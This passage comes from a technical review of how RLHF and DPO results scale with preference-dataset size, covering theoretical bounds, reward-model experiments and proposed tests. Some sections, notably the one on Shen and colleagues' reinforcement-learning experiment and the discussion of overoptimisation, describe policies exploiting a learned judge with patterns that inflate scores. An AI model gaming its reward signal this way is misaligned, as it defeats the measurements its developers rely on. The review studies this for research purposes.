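The half for data begins by counting responses. A set of n comparisons contains at most 2n different responses. Because rewards are independent, the labels reveal nothing about any other response, whose expected reward remains μ. A policy can therefore gain no more than Z, the largest value of R − μ among compared responses that suit the prompt, or zero if none is positive. On average, at most 2pn compared responses suit the prompt. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

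$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}(Z)} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big(e^{tZ}\big) \;\le\; 1 + 2pn\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \;\le\; (1 + 2pn)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pn) in place of K. Choosing the best t gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pn)). The argument holds even if the learner knows the exact reward of every compared response, so the bound is the same for perfect and noisy labels.

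The table uses σ = 1 and p = 0.01. Its last column gives the KL budget above which the data limit the reward more tightly than the budget does.

| Comparisons | Largest gain the data allow | KL budget at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.26 | 2.6 |
| 6,000 | 3.10 | 4.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.77 | 7.1 |
| 300,000 | 4.17 | 8.7 |

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 and the bound by 1.84. Doubling the bound requires raising 1 + 2pn to the fourth power, which takes a total of about 1.4 million comparisons when starting from 600 and about 6 × 10^16 when starting from 300,000.

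Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to log(pn), because a smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one risks overoptimisation. But their bound only levels off beyond this point, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues fall. They differ because, in the theoretical construction, each response's learned reward is its expected gold reward given the labels. The policy's average gold reward then equals its average learned reward, so a larger budget doesn't lower it. Gold reward can fall only if the reward model overestimates some of the responses the policy moves towards.

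### A dataset that comes close to the limit

Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that comes near the upper bound by taking about √(2n) responses and comparing every pair once. For n = 300,000 comparisons, this gives 774 responses and 299,151 pairs. If the labels always favour the response with the higher reward, they determine the full ranking of these responses.

For each new prompt, the policy draws up to e^K of the suitable responses at random and picks the highest-ranked. Choosing one particular response out of s, instead of a random one, costs at most log s in KL, so the policy stays within its budget. The best of s normal draws is about σ√(2 log s) above the mean when s is large. The gain therefore approaches at least

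$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(p\sqrt{2n})\}}$$

Since log √n is half of log n, this is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2 in the limit of very large n and K. The gap can be larger at practical sizes. With p = 0.01, the guarantee requires at least 80,000 comparisons. At 300,000, only about eight of the 774 ranked responses suit a typical prompt, and the best of them averages about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with an upper bound of 4.17.

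For noisy Bradley-Terry labels, the construction ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win. The same growth rate holds, but the constants in the proof are very loose. When σ = 1 and labels follow the usual logistic formula, the proof's upper bound on the reward lost through misranking falls below one standard deviation only with more than 10^35 responses. The actual loss should be small with far fewer. With 774 responses, each win share is an average over 773 labels, so its standard error is at most two percentage points.

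### Testing the curve with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues tested the growth rate with gold rewards from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They split the responses to each prompt into 300 pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons in total. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons.

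To evaluate a reward model, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gain in gold reward. They also used tilting, which weights each sampled response in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is its learned reward. This approximates the regularised optimum without training a policy. They used the gold reward to choose the best N and β, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't do.

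Each setting has ten reward models, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and four curves of the form a + b·f(n) fitted to them, one for each choice of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a curve explains, for four of the ten settings.

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √(log n) | log n | √n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
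| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to n or √n over this range. The evidence for preferring √(log n) to log n is much weaker. With the 0.6B model and noisy labels, log n fits slightly better under both methods, and no test on the 0.6B model shows a significant difference between the two. With exact labels, √(log n) fits the larger models' results significantly better. But the two curves are hard to tell apart over this range, because if they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most 4.2% of the total rise.

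In the dataset with noisy labels, 33.6% of labels contradicted the gold reward, about twice the rate of roughly 16% that InstructGPT's agreement rate implied under the simple assumptions used earlier. The fits became slightly worse with these labels but kept the same shape.

The dataset grows by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers only two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. The curve therefore shows the effect of adding prompts, and adding more comparisons per prompt could produce a different curve. A dataset with one comparison per prompt might reach the same gain with far fewer labels.

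Larger datasets also mean longer training. Training makes a single pass over the data with 600 comparisons per update, so a reward model trained on 600 comparisons gets one update and one trained on 300,000 gets 500. Gao and colleagues found that extra passes over a small dataset made no difference to gold reward, which suggests that new labels matter more than extra updates. But their test used at least 2,000 comparisons and a different training setup, so some of the early rise could still come from reward models that had barely started training.

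Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work. Policy training could change the results considerably. On safety and summarisation tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the greatest reward possible at each KL divergence, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could gain less from the same reward model, or gain at a different rate as n grows.

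### The experiment depends on generalisation

The close fit is surprising because the model assumes that labels give no information about responses outside the dataset. The experiment evaluates only on new prompts, with 8,192 fresh responses sampled for each, and the gain comes from a neural network that learns what good responses have in common and applies it to new ones.

Taken literally, the model would predict almost no growth in reward from adding more of these comparisons. Each response appears in only one pair, so a label can show only that the response beat one random opponent. The winner of two independent normal draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. With p = 0.01, even 600 pairs almost always include a winner that suits the prompt, so the largest gain would be about 0.56 at both 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The construction avoids this limit by comparing each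 response with hundreds of others.

Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise between prompts. The model is closer to the experiment if we read the pool loosely, as a set of general qualities rather than specific texts. Each new prompt might then reveal the value of a few more qualities. This hypothesis is reasonable, but a good fit to the total gain doesn't test it.

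Real rewards also differ from the model's normal distribution. On the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, all the reward distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75. Such distributions often have fewer very good responses than a normal distribution, so searching could stop finding better responses sooner than the theory predicts.

### How the results fit with the 1/n theorem

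The 1/n theorem in *Beyond RLHF* assumes a fixed target and a fixed class of policies, so every label improves the same estimate, even for responses outside the dataset. When rewards are independent, higher gains come instead from finding better responses in a larger pool, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

To see the difference in a simple case, suppose the gold reward is normal and the learned reward equals it plus an independent normal error with variance 1,000σ²/n, as it might if there were about 1,000 unknowns to estimate. The correlation between learned and gold reward is then 1/√(1 + 1,000/n), and the gain is σ√(2K) times that correlation. The table uses σ = 1 and K = 12.5, with p = 0.01 as before for the bound with independent rewards.

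| Comparisons | Gain with a fixed target | Bound with independent rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.06 | 2.26 |
| 6,000 | 4.63 | 3.10 |
| 60,000 | 4.96 | 3.77 |
| 600,000 | 5.00 | 4.33 |
| 6 million | 5.00 | 4.84 |

Both columns have a ceiling of 5 because K is fixed. With a fixed target, the gain is within 1% of the ceiling by 60,000 comparisons. The bound with independent rewards comes that close only at about 13 million. In the fixed-target case, going from 60,000 to 600,000 comparisons cuts the KL divergence from the best policy tenfold, from 0.21 to 0.021, but raises reward by less than 1%. A developer who measured only reward would see almost no effect from the extra data.

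The predictions differ more if the number of comparisons can grow. In *Beyond RLHF*, the ceiling is the target language model's average reward, and more data only brings the policy closer to it. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the gain has no ceiling as long as K and the pool of responses keep growing. If the pool is fixed at U possible responses, the same proof limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + pU)). For 10,000 responses and p = 0.01, this limit is 3.04σ, and the limit set by the data reaches the same value at 5,000 comparisons.

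A ceiling also appears if rewards have a maximum. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this case with a learned reward whose mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε². For any method, there are problems in which it falls short of some better policy by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where C is that policy's average density ratio to the reference policy. They also prove that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold.

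This result implies nearly the same KL budget for n comparisons. A policy with a KL of K from the reference policy has a C of at least e^K, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. If ε² falls in proportion to 1/n, the possible shortfall stays small only while e^K is small compared with n, so K can grow no faster than log n. The two theories differ on how much more reward a policy could get by moving further from the reference policy.

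The experiment with the 70B judge doesn't settle that disagreement, because all four fitted functions grow without limit. If curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, one in √(log n) completes half of its rise between those points by about 10,300 comparisons, and one in log n completes 46%. A curve that approaches a ceiling would have completed 94% by then if its shortfall were proportional to 1/n, and 79% if it were proportional to 1/√n. Because √(log n) fits the results closely, neither ceiling curve is likely to describe the whole range, although the 1/n theorem doesn't specify where its rate begins.

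A slower approach to a ceiling would be much harder to rule out. If the shortfall fell in proportion to n^(−0.1), the curve would have completed 53% of its rise by the same point. It would be almost indistinguishable from √(log n) on these data, yet further data could add at most about 1.2 times the rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

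## What experiments have measured as datasets grow

Experiments on dataset size mostly measure either how well a reward model predicts people's choices or how often a judge prefers a trained policy's responses. None of the experiments below measured a policy's distance from an expert policy. Reward models trained on more comparisons get steadily better at recognising right answers, but not at predicting matters of taste. Policies trained on more comparisons usually improve a little, and choosing better comparisons has often helped them more than adding more.

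### Reward models trained on millions of comparisons

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. For each question, they sampled two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over the data, using 10,000 comparisons per update.

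They then tested the models on pairs from other sources. Adversarial tests pair a good response with one that reads well but contains an error or misses the point. Objective tests pair right and wrong answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. Subjective tests use preferences from people or GPT-4.

| Kind of test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 tests) | Power law | Power law | Power law |
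| Objective (6 tests) | No improvement | Weak power law on two, rising loss on harder ones | Power law on all six |
| Subjective (3 tests) | No trend | No trend | No trend |

Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same percentage. If that percentage were 5%, going from 1 million to 15 million comparisons would cut the loss by 18%. The 1/n rate is one particular power law, so finding that the loss follows a power law doesn't confirm that rate. It applies to the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, measured on pairs like those in the training data.

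The source and labelling method stayed the same as n grew, but the amount of training increased, because in a single pass a model trained on twice as many comparisons also receives twice as many updates. The 72B model's training loss dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million comparisons. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of a more general representation of preferences, but it happened in one run and could have another cause.

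Much of the later improvement came from comparisons in which voters had preferred the shorter answer. The model's agreement with voters on these started at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. When voters had preferred the longer answer, the model agreed with them 82% of the time from very early in training. It quickly learned that voters usually prefer longer answers, but needed far more comparisons to learn the exceptions.

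As training continued, the models relied less on length and formatting, while some judges still favoured long, heavily formatted responses. This could partly explain why the models didn't improve on subjective tests. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for these features, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on two of the three subjective tests, but extra data still didn't help.

StackExchange voters may also want different things from the people in the subjective tests. More of their votes would then bring the reward model closer to the wrong preferences. The source mattered even when the number of comparisons was equal. Trained on 800,000 comparisons from a single website, the 7B model had an accuracy of 76.7% with StackExchange, 66.1% with Quora and 59.5% with Reddit on a general benchmark labelled mostly by GPT-4. StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 75.0%, so restricting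 the topics lowered accuracy much less than switching to Quora or Reddit.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models on three datasets built for preference training, starting either from an ordinary language model or from one already trained on forum votes. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 responses from a 7B Qwen model, and a judge scored the choices on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The table shows the results for 7B reward models.

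| Dataset | Comparisons | Arena-Hard, ordinary start | Arena-Hard, forum-trained start | Harmlessness accuracy, ordinary start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 72.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 | 69.7% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 | 62.9% |

When training started from the ordinary model, using over 100 times as many comparisons raised the Arena-Hard score by 6.5 points but lowered accuracy on a harmlessness test by almost ten points. The datasets also differ in content and labelling, so neither change shows the effect of size alone. The forum-trained model did better with 7,000 comparisons than the ordinary one with 100,000, which suggests that cheap forum votes can replace some purpose-built comparisons.

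### Why better prediction need not improve a policy

Accuracy weights every test pair equally, but a policy optimised against a reward model depends mostly on the responses with the highest scores. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses have a flaw that the reward model scores very highly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most about two percentage points. But a set of 256 samples contains at least one flawed response 92% of the time, and best-of-256 sampling would then choose a flawed response.

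Wang and colleagues used best-of-256 sampling from a single 7B model to test their forum-trained reward models at different stages of training. Best-of-256 sampling has a KL divergence of about 4.5 from the reference policy regardless of the reward model, so differences in score reflect only the quality of the selected responses.

The best amount of data depended on the benchmark. With the 72B reward model, results on AlpacaEval peaked at 600,000 comparisons, while results on Arena-Hard kept improving until 10 million. The reward model chose shorter responses as training went on. Arena-Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, whereas AlpacaEval's judge is only instructed to pick the best output, and AlpacaEval's unadjusted scores correlate strongly with response length. Performance on the three subjective prediction tests levelled off at around 3 million comparisons, so those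 tests would have been a poor guide to the best dataset size for either benchmark.

Reinforcement learning produced similarly uneven gains. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter policy against two reward models, only one of which was trained on forum votes. The policy scored higher with that reward model than with the other, by 7.9 points on their in-house coding test, 2.1 on Arena-Hard and 0.1 on AlpacaEval.

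### More prompts for reinforcement learning

Extra prompts for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF don't count towards n. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tested whether such prompts help anyway. They added 5 million new prompts to their original 1 million and trained a model with about 25 billion parameters. Its overall test score was 37.7, the same as with the original prompts alone. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

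The problem seems to have been the reward, not a shortage of prompts. For most tasks, a learned judge compared the policy's response with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the responses and found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and contained patterns that artificially raised the score. Adding such prompts gives the policy more opportunities to exploit the judge.

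Scores on tasks with automatic checks, such as running the policy's code, improved throughout training. On tasks where the judge had a correct answer to compare with, scores improved until about step 2,800. On tasks where the judge had only a good response from the starting model, scores began to fall after about step 2,100.

Shen and colleagues then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, since these are harder to exploit. With a 150-billion-parameter model, this selection raised the overall score on a more difficult test set from 34.0 to 35.1. With the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% made performance worse. They conclude that good prompts are scarce, but a wider selection also includes higher-scoring prompts, so this test changed the quality of the prompts as well as their number.

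The length of training may also have limited the benefit of the larger pool. Using all 6 million prompts once in 4,000 steps would take 1,500 prompts per step, so smaller batches would leave some prompts unused.

These findings are compatible with the Tulu 3 result that unique prompts improved DPO. In DPO, each new prompt comes with a new labelled comparison, whereas the new prompts in this experiment came only with scores from an existing judge. A better judge might have made the extra prompts more useful, but the experiment didn't vary the number of comparisons used to train the judge.

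### More comparisons from the same sources

Training on random subsets of a single dataset comes closest to varying only dataset size, because the quality and mix of sources stay roughly constant. Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, studied DPO this way. They combined three public datasets and trained a 7B model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the 67,248 training comparisons, with three random seeds for each size. A judge compared each trained model with the starting model on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. The score was the trained model's percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses.

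Scores generally rose with dataset size but dipped at the 60% subset. One of the three runs showed a different pattern from the other two. MT-Bench has only 80 questions with two turns each, so chance alone could easily shift a single model's score by six points, and the dip may be noise. Training also took longer on larger subsets, ranging from about two hours to a day.

The mix of sources seemed to matter more than the number of comparisons. The combined dataset scored 15.4 points, averaged over all five sizes. The largest single source provided about three quarters of the combined data, but on its own it scored at most 8.3 points, with up to 50,880 comparisons. Replacing some of its comparisons with ones from other sources therefore appears to have helped more than adding more from the same source, although MT-Bench is noisy and the size of the difference is uncertain.

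Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also compared random subsets with full datasets in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained five models on UltraFeedback with DPO, using all the training comparisons, a random subset, or a subset of the same size selected for the model being trained. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, adjusted for response length.

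| Model | Share of data in subsets | Random subset | All data | Selected subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 61.5% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 79.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 67.4% | 65.9% | 78.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 86.1% |

Using all the data instead of a random subset raised the win rate by 0.5 points on average, although it lowered the win rate for three of the five models. Selecting the subset instead of choosing it at random raised the win rate by 9.5 points on average.

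The small effect of n doesn't rule out gains from more data, because n less than doubled. If gold reward followed the √(log n) curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted, going from 32,000 to 50,000 comparisons would add only about 7% of the rise between 600 and 300,000. A curve that had nearly reached a ceiling would also look flat over this range.

### More samples per prompt

*Finding the Sweet Spot* sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained DPO on one pair per prompt, with the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. For the four Llama and Mistral models tested, AlpacaEval results fluctuated or eventually declined as the number of samples per prompt grew. The prompts and the number of comparisons stayed the same, so the cause must be which responses made up the pairs.

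A formula from Pan and colleagues suggests why this might happen. If the chosen responses come from a distribution π_w and the rejected ones come independently from π_l, then DPO with unlimited data approaches

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Let u be the share of the model's own responses that have a lower reward than y, and let N be the number of samples. Choosing the best of N multiplies the frequency of y by about Nu^(N−1). Choosing the worst of N multiplies it by about N(1 − u)^(N−1). If the samples come from the reference policy, the target becomes

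$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{u}{1-u}\right)^{(N-1)/\beta}$$

Raising N from 5 to 200 increases the exponent from 4/β to 199/β, which has the same effect as dividing β by about 50. Pairing the best response with the worst therefore weakens the regularisation as N grows, and the policy may start to exploit errors in the reward model. This calculation is only a rough guide because the experiment drew both responses from the same set of samples, so they were not independent.

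The remedy is to keep the best of N samples as the chosen response but use the worst of only five as the rejected one. The ratio π_w/π_l is then proportional to u^(N−1)/(1 − u)^4, which rises much less steeply among the highest-scoring responses. With this change, results improved as N grew from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct did slightly worse at 200 than at 100.

The remedy fixed the decline, but the extra sampling seems to have added little. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 42.0% with best-against-worst pairs and 49.1% with the remedy. *Finding the Sweet Spot* also quotes another team's result of 48.2% for this model with only five samples per prompt. The difference is about one point for 80 times as many samples, though the two teams' training runs may have differed in other ways.

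Part of the difficulty is that, when rewards are normally distributed, the best of five responses averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 averages only 2.7.

The researchers also tested pairs of responses at fixed positions in the reward distribution. The best results usually came from a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one two below it, which gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%. The remedy uses the worst of five responses as a substitute for a response two standard deviations below the mean, but when rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below.

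The size of the gap may therefore matter more than the exact position of the rejected response. With 200 samples, the remedy produces an average gap of about 3.9 standard deviations, close to the gap of 4 for the best fixed pairing. Best-against-worst pairs have a gap of about 5.5 and are very easy to tell apart. They gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings whose loss the researchers tracked, but did not produce the best models.

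### Very small datasets

With fewer than 100 prompts, adding comparisons to the same prompts can bring no improvement. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. In each comparison, Shakespeare's continuation was the preferred response and one of the model's attempts was the rejected response. They measured quality with chrF, which scores how closely the short character sequences in a continuation match those in the original.

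| Supervised training | DPO data | chrF before DPO | Best chrF with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 131 training sonnets | 97 pairs from the same sonnets | 41.75 | 41.94 |
| Half the sonnets | 65 pairs from the other half | 41.46 | 41.74 |
| Half the sonnets | 325 pairs from the same 65 prompts | 41.46 | 41.46 |

In the last row, the model performed best before any DPO. Feng and Yang conclude that the extra pairs reinforced a narrow set of prompts and made training unstable.

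Another possible explanation is the number of updates. With eight pairs per update, the 65-pair dataset takes nine updates per pass, so its best result, at four passes, came after about 36 updates. The 325-pair dataset takes 41 updates in its first pass, so the model trained on it could have improved and then declined before the first measurement. The extra rejected continuations were also closer to Shakespeare's than the original 65 were, because the smaller dataset used the lowest-scoring attempt for each prompt.

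The 325 pairs also reused the same 65 continuations by Shakespeare, so they contained no more information about the expert than the original 65 pairs. The first two rows also suggest that the pairs were useful because of the demonstrations in them. Supervised training on all the sonnets gave a score of 41.75, and supervised training on half of them followed by DPO on the other half gave 41.74, so the second half was about as useful for DPO as for supervised training.

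Differences this small are hard to interpret. The development set had only 12 poems, and Feng and Yang reported the best pass for each dataset, which favours DPO. In a separate test of sampling temperature, their best supervised model scored 41.86 at the setting they used for these results. The gain in the first row would be 0.08 instead of 0.19 if measured against that score.

### Selecting pairs for a particular model

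The gains Zhang and colleagues found from selecting pairs depend on measuring how useful each pair is to the model being trained. They used an approximation of an influence function, which estimates how training on a pair would change the loss on a separate validation set. They calculated how closely the pair's gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters, matches the average gradient for the validation set.

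In a preliminary test, researchers sorted 5,000 preference pairs by influence, split them into thirds, and continued training on each third separately. Training on the least influential pairs worsened performance on held-out comparisons. Training on the most influential pairs lowered the loss at first but later raised it, apparently because the model overfitted to a few pairs. The middle third gave steady improvement.

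Calculating influence takes about ten hours for 5,000 pairs on a model with roughly 1 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two quantities that take about five minutes to calculate. One is how much a pair's loss falls when they switch to a second model trained on the validation set. The other is the gap between the two responses in the model's own implied reward. They kept the pairs in the middle range on both.

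The pairs selected for different models overlapped only partly, with more overlap between models from the same family. A pair that helps one model may therefore be useless or harmful to another. This is a problem for any curve that describes a dataset only by its size n, because the same 10,000 comparisons could help one model more than another.

Llama-3.1-8B trained only on the discarded pairs still beat its starting point 64% of the time on UltraFeedback prompts. But training on all the pairs gave a win rate 6.4 points lower than training on the selected ones. If every run made the same number of passes over its data, the full dataset also meant more updates, so overtraining could account for part of this difference. Overtraining can't explain why the selected pairs also did better than random subsets of the same size.

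This kind of selection doesn't reduce the number of labels that developers need to collect, because the method uses people's preference between the two responses in each pair to decide whether to keep the pair. It also set aside 20% of the comparisons for validation. Han and colleagues' method, by contrast, could save labelling costs because it chooses pairs before they are labelled.

### Better chosen responses

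Pan and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the quality of the responses. They gathered several responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a large reward model to rank five per prompt. They trained an 8B model with DPO on different pairings of these responses. Before DPO, the model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was 12.7%.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval win rate |
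|---|---|---|
| Fourth-best | Worst | 25.8% |
| Third-best | Worst | 26.7% |
| Second-best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second-best | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response added 10.7 points to the score, while changing the rejected one from second-best to worst added 2.9. In a further test, Pan and colleagues improved the chosen responses while keeping the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses roughly constant, which added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap without changing the chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

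Much of the benefit came from imitation. Supervised training on the best responses alone reached 35.8%, less than one percentage point below DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones. The preference labels were still important for identifying which responses to imitate.

Rejected responses seem to matter less in Pan and colleagues' experiments than in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, perhaps because the responses came from different sources. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, each model learned only from its own samples, so it could already produce even the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues used responses from other models, and some of these were probably much better than their model's usual output, so learning to imitate them could improve it more.

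In the formula from Pan and colleagues, improving the chosen responses can change the policy that training approaches, while adding comparisons brings the trained policy closer to it. Experiments on response quality therefore don't contradict theories about the number of comparisons, n.

A larger dataset can still produce higher scores than one with better pairs. Pan and colleagues ran the same tests on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. Open Assistant's best pairing gave a score of 20.9%, below the 25.8% from UltraFeedback's weakest pairing. UltraFeedback had about nine times as many prompts, though the two datasets also differ in content and response quality.

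### What changed along with dataset size

The table lists the main experiments and what else changed in each.

| Study | Quantity varied | Range | Measure | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Comparisons for a reward model | Up to 15 million | Test loss | Falls on adversarial tests and, at 72B, on all objective tests, but not on subjective ones | Updates |
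| Shen and colleagues | Prompts for reinforcement learning | 1 million to 6 million | Overall test score | No change | Mix of prompts |
| Shen and colleagues | Share of new prompts added | 10% to 50% | Overall test score | Falls | Prompt quality |
| Bernardelle and Demartini | Comparisons for DPO | 13,450 to 67,248 | Wins minus losses on MT-Bench | Generally rises, with a dip at 60% | Updates |
| Zhang and colleagues | Comparisons for DPO, random subsets | 52–64% to 100% of the data | Win rate | Rises 0.5 points on average | Probably updates |
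| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | Samples per prompt | 5 to 200 | AlpacaEval win rate | Stalls or falls with best-against-worst pairs, mostly rises with the remedy | Reward gap within pairs |
| Feng and Yang | Comparisons on the same 65 prompts | 65 to 325 | chrF | Gain falls from 0.28 to 0 | Updates and rejected responses |
| Pan and colleagues | Quality of chosen responses | Fourth-best to best | AlpacaEval win rate | Rises 10.7 points | Reward gap within pairs |

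The random subsets give the clearest evidence on n, but larger subsets usually also meant more updates. Feng and Yang partly separated dataset size from the number of updates in another task, in which GPT-2 judged whether two questions meant the same thing. They trained on either 28,300 or 283,000 labelled examples for about the same length of time, making fewer passes over the larger set. After about 15 minutes, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 86.2 with the larger set and 82.3 with the smaller one. After about half an hour, the scores were 87.1 and about 82.9. Extra training on the smaller set helped little, so most of the larger set's advantage came from new examples.

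That test used ordinary supervised training, but the task has only two possible answers, so a comparison between the right and wrong answers contains the same information as a label giving the right one. When Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 with DPO alone on the full dataset in the form of comparisons, its accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 89.9% from supervised training. New examples would therefore probably be better than repeated ones for comparisons in this task too. Open-ended writing is different, because a comparison there shows only that one response is better than another, and many other good responses may be missing from the data.

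## Experiments that would test the theory

Benchmark win rates can't test a convergence rate, because nobody knows how often the expert policy would win. Suppose a policy beats the reference policy 60% of the time after training on 1,000 labels and 65% of the time after 10,000. If the expert would win 65.6% of the time, the policy's shortfall from the expert has fallen about tenfold, which matches a 1/n rate. If the expert would win 67.3%, the shortfall has fallen by a factor of 3.2, which matches a 1/√n rate. If the expert would win 80%, it has fallen by only a quarter. With 800 test prompts, the standard error of a measured win rate is about 1.7 points, as large as the difference between the first two expert win rates.

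The four experiments below are proposals, though published studies have done parts of the first three. Those three use simulated labels so that researchers know the expert policy or can control how the data relate to it. The fourth uses human labels and measures reward.

### An expert chosen in advance

Researchers can make the expert known by choosing it before they create any labels. They could take a small language model as the reference policy and a fine-tuned copy of it, q, as the expert. The reference policy supplies two responses to each prompt, and the researchers draw the label at random, preferring the first response with probability

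$$\sigma\left(\beta_0 \log\frac{q(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta_0 \log\frac{q(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

This makes β₀ log(q/π_ref) the true reward, so the regularised optimum at β = β₀ is exactly q. The labels fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the trained model can represent q because the two have the same architecture. Labels cost almost nothing, so the researchers can train DPO on anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons, measure the KL divergence from q, and fit

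$$\text{error} = \text{floor} + \frac{b}{n^{\alpha}}$$

With good coverage, the theory predicts a floor of zero and an exponent α of 1 once n is large enough. If α were clearly below 1 at the largest dataset sizes, that would show that the 1/n rate doesn't describe networks trained in practice on that much data, though it would not refute the theorem.

The exponent is easy to misjudge when a curve has a floor. In the next table, one curve has a floor of 0.05, b = 500 and α = 1. The other has no floor and falls as 1/√n from the same starting point.

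| Comparisons | Floor of 0.05 plus 500/n | No floor, 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.051 | 0.017 |

A study that trained only on 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons could not distinguish the two curves, because both drop tenfold between those sizes. The curves differ at 10,000, and by 1,000,000 they are a factor of three apart. Seven sizes, each about 3.2 times the last, would cover the range and provide four more measurements than the three fitted parameters require. Even then, the fit could miss a floor much smaller than the last measured error.

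Once the researchers have an error curve without a floor, they could violate one assumption at a time. Flipping 10% of the labels should add a floor, and so should training an adapter too small to represent q. If the error still fell towards zero after either change, the explanation of that floor would be wrong.

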